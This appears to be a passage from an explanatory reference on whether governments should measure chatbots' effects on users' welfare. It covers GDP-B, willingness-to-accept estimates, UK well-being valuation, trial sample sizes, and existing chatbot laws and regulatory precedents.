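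OpenAI has been under similar pressure. In October 2025, two months after it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. A release test that favoured a model people used less would have made that goal harder to meet.

Companies do have some commercial reasons to run the test. OpenAI had to make an embarrassing withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, and by November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. Users who regret what a chatbot did for them may eventually cancel, so a survey after three months could help a company predict losses that a short A/B test would miss. OpenAI argues that its interests and its users' are the same, because people who get real help will stay subscribed for a long time. The argument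 is weakest for products that help people quickly and then aren't needed, and for products that people can't bring themselves to leave.

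## Whether regulators and statistical agencies could use these measures

If AI companies don't measure how their products affect users, governments could. A statistical agency doesn't need a company's permission to ask people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and it already surveys them about their jobs and spending. It can publish uncertain estimates as experimental statistics. A regulator could order companies to run the tests that only companies can run, but it would need stronger evidence than the agency, because acting on an uncertain result could keep a useful product off the market.

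### Free goods in the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods at their prices, so what a free chatbot is worth to its users adds nothing to it. GDP can even fall when a free service replaces a paid one. Brynjolfsson, Collis and three other economists have proposed a companion measure called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. The simpler of its two versions adds one term to GDP:

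- Total income = GDP + *m*
- GDP-B growth = growth in total income, after removing inflation

Here *m* is households' combined WTA, the extra income they would need to be as well off without the free goods as they are with them. Suppose GDP is $1,000 in two successive years and prices stay the same. In the second year, a free service appears, and people would want a combined $20 to give it up. GDP does not grow, but GDP-B grows by 2%.

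The second version adds up changes in consumer surplus. For a new good, this requires a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good in the year before it appeared. Economists have to estimate this price, whereas the first version requires only *m* and published GDP figures.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. They put the contribution of smartphone improvements at about 0.63 points. The Facebook estimate comes from real offers to a representative sample of American internet users. The smartphone estimate relies on valuations of phone cameras from a Dutch university laboratory, so it is a much weaker guide to a national total.

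The same method gives a rough figure for chatbots. The estimated American surplus rose from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. By this reference's calculation, that increase would add about 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth in an economy of about $31 trillion.

How much to trust such a figure depends on where the increase comes from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split each change in the surplus into a part due to new users, a part due to higher valuations, and a remainder due to both. Applying this split to their published figures for July 2025 to March 2026 attributes $19 billion of the $56 billion increase to new users, $31 billion to higher valuations and $5 billion to the combination. Nearly two thirds of the increase therefore depends at least partly on the valuations, which are sensitive to the cap on offers.

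GDP-B would also count dependence as growth. The bookkeeper who lost his skill gained $10 a month from AI throughout, but his WTA rose from $10 to $85, and GDP-B would record that $75 increase as an improvement. It would add $55 a month for the average student on TikTok, even though the same students would be better off if nobody at their university used it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly objects that WTA-based methods leave open what to do about adapted or manipulated preferences. It proposes judging an economy mainly by people's lasting capability to flourish, but a statistician would then have to decide how to measure flourishing.

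Official statisticians have been interested in GDP-B but cautious about it. In *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019), Paul Schreyer of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called the work inspiring. He later suggested treating free apps as tools households use to produce their own leisure, much as they use an oven to make dinner. He would put the results in satellite accounts, separate tables that follow the rules of the national accounts but leave GDP unchanged. According to Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, Britain's Office for National Statistics has also considered adjusting its figures for free goods.

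So far the ONS has broadened its statistics in other ways. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports life satisfaction beside GDP per head. The ONS also publishes wider income accounts that include unpaid household work and services from nature. The main data sources it lists for those accounts do not include a survey of how much money people would accept to give up free digital goods.

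A satellite account for chatbots would be a sensible next step. An agency could ask the same questions of a larger, more representative sample than an online panel, keep the offers unchanged from year to year, and publish the median and totals under several caps instead of one total.

### What official appraisal accepts as evidence

Before adopting a regulation, governments often estimate its costs and benefits in money, following guidance on which evidence officials may use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* sets the British rules. Officials start from market prices. If prices are missing or misleading, they can infer values from what people do, such as how far people travel to a free park. They may rely on stated preferences, which are survey answers about hypothetical deals, only when they lack robust data on behaviour. They may also use well-being valuation, which estimates how something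 changes people's life satisfaction.

A British official assessing a rule on chatbots would have to treat the $172 billion estimate with caution because it comes from a hypothetical survey. Choices people made under an enforced offer would be stronger evidence. The Green Book also recognises that a good may be worse for people's well-being than they realise, which is a reason to look beyond both hypothetical and real choices.

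American guidance gives officials less room to use well-being. The main document is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025. That version allows both revealed and stated preferences, with strict conditions for surveys, and describes willingness to pay as generally easier to measure than willingness to accept. It sets no standard value for life satisfaction.

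Since 2021, the British Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* has valued one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 per person per year in 2019 prices. The guidance calls this unit a WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. It also gives a range from £10,000 to £16,000, with each end based on a different calculation.

- Health: the Treasury valued a year in full health at £70,158. A person with no health problems averages about 8 out of 10, and the guidance assumes that a life as bad as death would score 1. Dividing £70,158 by these seven points gives £10,023.
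- Income: one study estimated that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of income. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649.

Both figures depend on debatable assumptions. A small survey put the score for a life as bad as death at about 2, which would raise the first figure to £11,693. If income had half the assumed effect on life satisfaction, the second would double. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes the evidence as robust, but the Treasury warns that such values are very sensitive to the estimated effect of income.

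The £13,000 figure still stands. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), a member of Parliament asked in June whether the government would update the guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no new value. Officials convert the old one into current prices with a formula:

- Current value = £13,000 × (growth in prices) × (growth in real GDP per head)^1.3

They also adjust it for how long the effect lasts. *The impact of social prescribing on well-being outcomes in a nationwide analysis* did this for patients whom health services had referred to community activities, following them for two and a half months. A one-point gain over that time is worth about £2,700. A referral cost £466, so a gain of 0.17 points would have covered the cost.

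### Putting WTA and well-being on one scale

The same value can show how far chatbots would have to lower users' life satisfaction to cancel their benefit. The Green Book calls this break-even figure a switching value. This reference's own calculation starts from the mean WTA of $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year. It assumes that British prices have risen by 25% since 2019, that real GDP per head is unchanged, and that a pound buys $1.30.

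| Value of one point for a year, 2019 prices | Current prices | In dollars | Loss that cancels $1,494 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £12,500 | $16,250 | 0.092 points |
| £13,000 | £16,250 | $21,125 | 0.071 points |
| £16,000 | £20,000 | $26,000 | 0.057 points |

At the central value, a user whose score fell from 7.50 to 7.43 for a year would lose as much as the average user says chatbots are worth. For the median user, whose WTA was $11.48 a month, a fall of 0.0065 points for a year would be an equivalent loss.

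Existing trials could easily miss a life-satisfaction loss as small as 0.071 points. If life satisfaction has a typical SD of two points, that loss is 0.035 SD. A trial would need about 12,500 people per group to detect it reliably, by the sample-size formula for comparing two versions of a model. Zhao and colleagues chose the size of their two-week ChatGPT trial to detect 0.30 SD, or 0.6 points. The French trial of daily AI conversations, with 12,365 people in total, would have had roughly an even chance of detecting the smaller loss. No realistic trial could detect the median user's break-even loss, which would require about 1.5 million people per group.

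The French trial found lower life satisfaction. A fall of 0.04 SD, about the smallest that would have been statistically significant, would amount to a loss of about $140 over a month, slightly more than the average American's WTA of $124.50. This doesn't show that chatbots leave people worse off, because the trial added one kind of use for 28 days, while the WTA covers everything people do with AI.

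Large benefits are possible too. The Mexican therapy app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations over six months. If life satisfaction also rose by 0.29 standard deviations, the gain would be worth about $6,100 per woman at the British value.

If officials adjust WTA for a fall in life satisfaction, they should subtract only the effects that users did not foresee. A user who knows that late-night conversations make her unhappy may already accept less money to give up the product, so subtracting that unhappiness would count it twice. HM Treasury also says that the two kinds of valuation should not generally be expected to agree, because people care about things besides their own satisfaction.

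The comparison also measures the benefit of chatbots by WTA, but values life satisfaction at a figure the Treasury describes as average WTP. If everyone's WTP for chatbots were 40% of their WTA, as Maya's is, the benefit would fall to about $600 a year, and a loss of 0.028 points of life satisfaction would cancel it.

Anglian Water, a British water company, commissioned estimates of the harm from flooding using both methods for a price review in 2019. Sewage flooding inside a home came to £145,220 by well-being valuation and £101,500 by a stated-preference survey. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury's guidance suggests that the difference arose partly because the well-being estimate came from real floods, while the survey asked about hypothetical risks. Officials could also present both figures for chatbots, but they would have to decide which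 to believe if one were positive and the other negative.

### What the law asks of AI products

The main laws on companion chatbots require companies to prevent particular harms. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because the company has become better at noticing distress, so it is a weak measure of how users are faring. An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that clause.

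New York has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to addressing whether users benefit. Suppliers have a legal defence if, among other things, they have a written policy that provides for regular efficacy reviews and puts users' mental health and safety before engagement or profit. But the law doesn't require every supplier to prove that its chatbot works.

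The European Union's Digital Services Act requires designated online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. Independent auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks. The law is awkward to apply to chatbots because it was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the duties for search engines may not cover a conversation about loneliness. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law against manipulative and addictive design.

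Rules on outside testing mostly concern other dangers. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models provides for independent evaluators to look for risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. Proposals in 2026 for compulsory outside tests have had much the same focus, so a model could pass all these tests and still waste its users' time.

None of these laws requires a company to show that its typical user is better off. The nearest general rule in the United States applies to advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it, and scientific evidence if the claim is about health. A company that advertises an AI companion as a cure for loneliness would need to support that claim, but the rule does not require a company to measure its product's effects if it makes no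 claims about them.

Some regulators can already get data from AI companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children and how they make money from engagement. The EU's access rules could let outside researchers study the logs of covered services. But logs contain only what companies record, and if nobody has run a randomised comparison, neither power by itself will produce one.

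### The case for requiring measurement

The best argument for a legal requirement is that a company that measures harm now takes a legal risk that its competitors can avoid by not measuring it. A common rule would remove this disadvantage. It would also let buyers compare products, which they can't do if each company chooses its own questions.

Some harms also fall on people who don't use the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) used their TikTok experiment to argue for regulation in *Product market traps in social media*, a paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The average amount students would pay to have TikTok switched off across their campus for four weeks rose from $24 to $43 when the economists included students who didn't use it. A company that surveyed only its customers would miss that difference.

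The paper discusses taxes, limits on children's use, competition policy and voluntary schemes that help people leave a platform together. It makes its strongest case for regulating features that increase demand by making life worse for non-users. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for using it was fear of missing out. An AI company could create similar pressure if, for example, people needed its assistant to join a shared project or reach a firm's customer service.

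Bursztyn and colleagues' result on social media is not enough to justify a tax or ban on chatbots, because many uses of chatbots involve no social pressure. But it is a good reason to run the three-step procedure on chatbots before deciding.

Governments also regulate when nobody has measured the effects. In June 2026 the UK government announced a plan to ban social media companies from serving under-16s, and in its July response it added a ban on sexualised AI services. Morning Star's *Government has carried out no modelling on under-16 social media ban impacts* reports that the technology department (DSIT) had not modelled how such a ban would affect mental health or access to news, because there was no agreed evidence. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* had also described a lack of high-quality causal evidence.

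The government did pilot curfews, daily limits and removing the apps with more than 300 families, and teenagers slept better and felt less stressed, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026). DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) added interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds. If the families were spread evenly over the three restrictions, a comparison of any two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, which is over six times the effect of leaving Facebook on adults' mood. A ban may still be right, since waiting for better evidence also exposes children to whatever harm there is. Compulsory measurement from the start would have given the government better evidence for that decision.

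### The case against, and two precedents

One objection is paternalism. A regulator who counts Maya's late-night conversations as a loss because she scores lower on life satisfaction replaces her view of what matters with a questionnaire. Publishing results is easier to defend than requiring a minimum score, because it leaves her free to use the product. But the choice of outcomes would still influence what companies build, so if regulators measured loneliness and ignored skill, companies would work on reducing loneliness.

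The tests also intrude on privacy because researchers would have to link people's reports of their mood to records of what they use. The direct cost is modest for a company with a billion users but serious for a start-up, which might not have 12,500 users to put in each group. A rule requiring these tests for every product could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

Drug approval is the obvious precedent for requiring proof of benefit. From 1938, American law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. Chatbot law today resembles the 1938 rule in addressing safety but not benefit, though it defines safety more narrowly.

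A drug, however, is a fixed substance that its maker can test against a stated purpose, while a chatbot has thousands of uses and may change every few weeks. Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Others dispute that estimate, but delay would certainly matter for products that improve as fast as AI models. The comparison works best for an app that claims to treat depression, which has one purpose and a measurable outcome. The Mexican trial shows that such a product can be tested.

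Environmental damage is a better precedent for handling disputed methods. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists surveyed Americans who would never visit the coast to find out what preventing another such spill was worth to them. They estimated a total of about $2.8 billion, and economists working for Exxon attacked the method. The US government then asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. In 1993 the panel concluded that the surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages if researchers followed strict rules, such as reminding people of their budgets and of substitutes, and testing whether people value a larger benefit more than a smaller one.

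The panel also recommended asking about willingness to pay instead of willingness to accept, as the more conservative choice. That advice would drastically change the estimates for free digital goods, given that Sunstein found a twentyfold gap between the two measures for Facebook. In court, a company and a regulator would each prefer the question that suited them, so a regulator would have to set the wording, the offers and the comparison in advance, as the panel did for environmental surveys.

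Even under fixed rules, a company that knows the date and content of a test can make its assistant more helpful for those weeks, as carmakers once tuned engines to pass emissions tests. To make this harder, a regulator could choose the participants itself, keep some of the outcomes it measures secret until the test ends, and repeat the survey months later.

These objections are much stronger against a licence than against a duty to measure and publish. A workable rule could require companies with tens of millions of users to run the three-month release test on major changes and put an outside team in charge of the surveys and results. The rule would not take a product off the market if the test failed to find a benefit, because even a trial with 12,500 people in each group could miss a loss large enough to matter.
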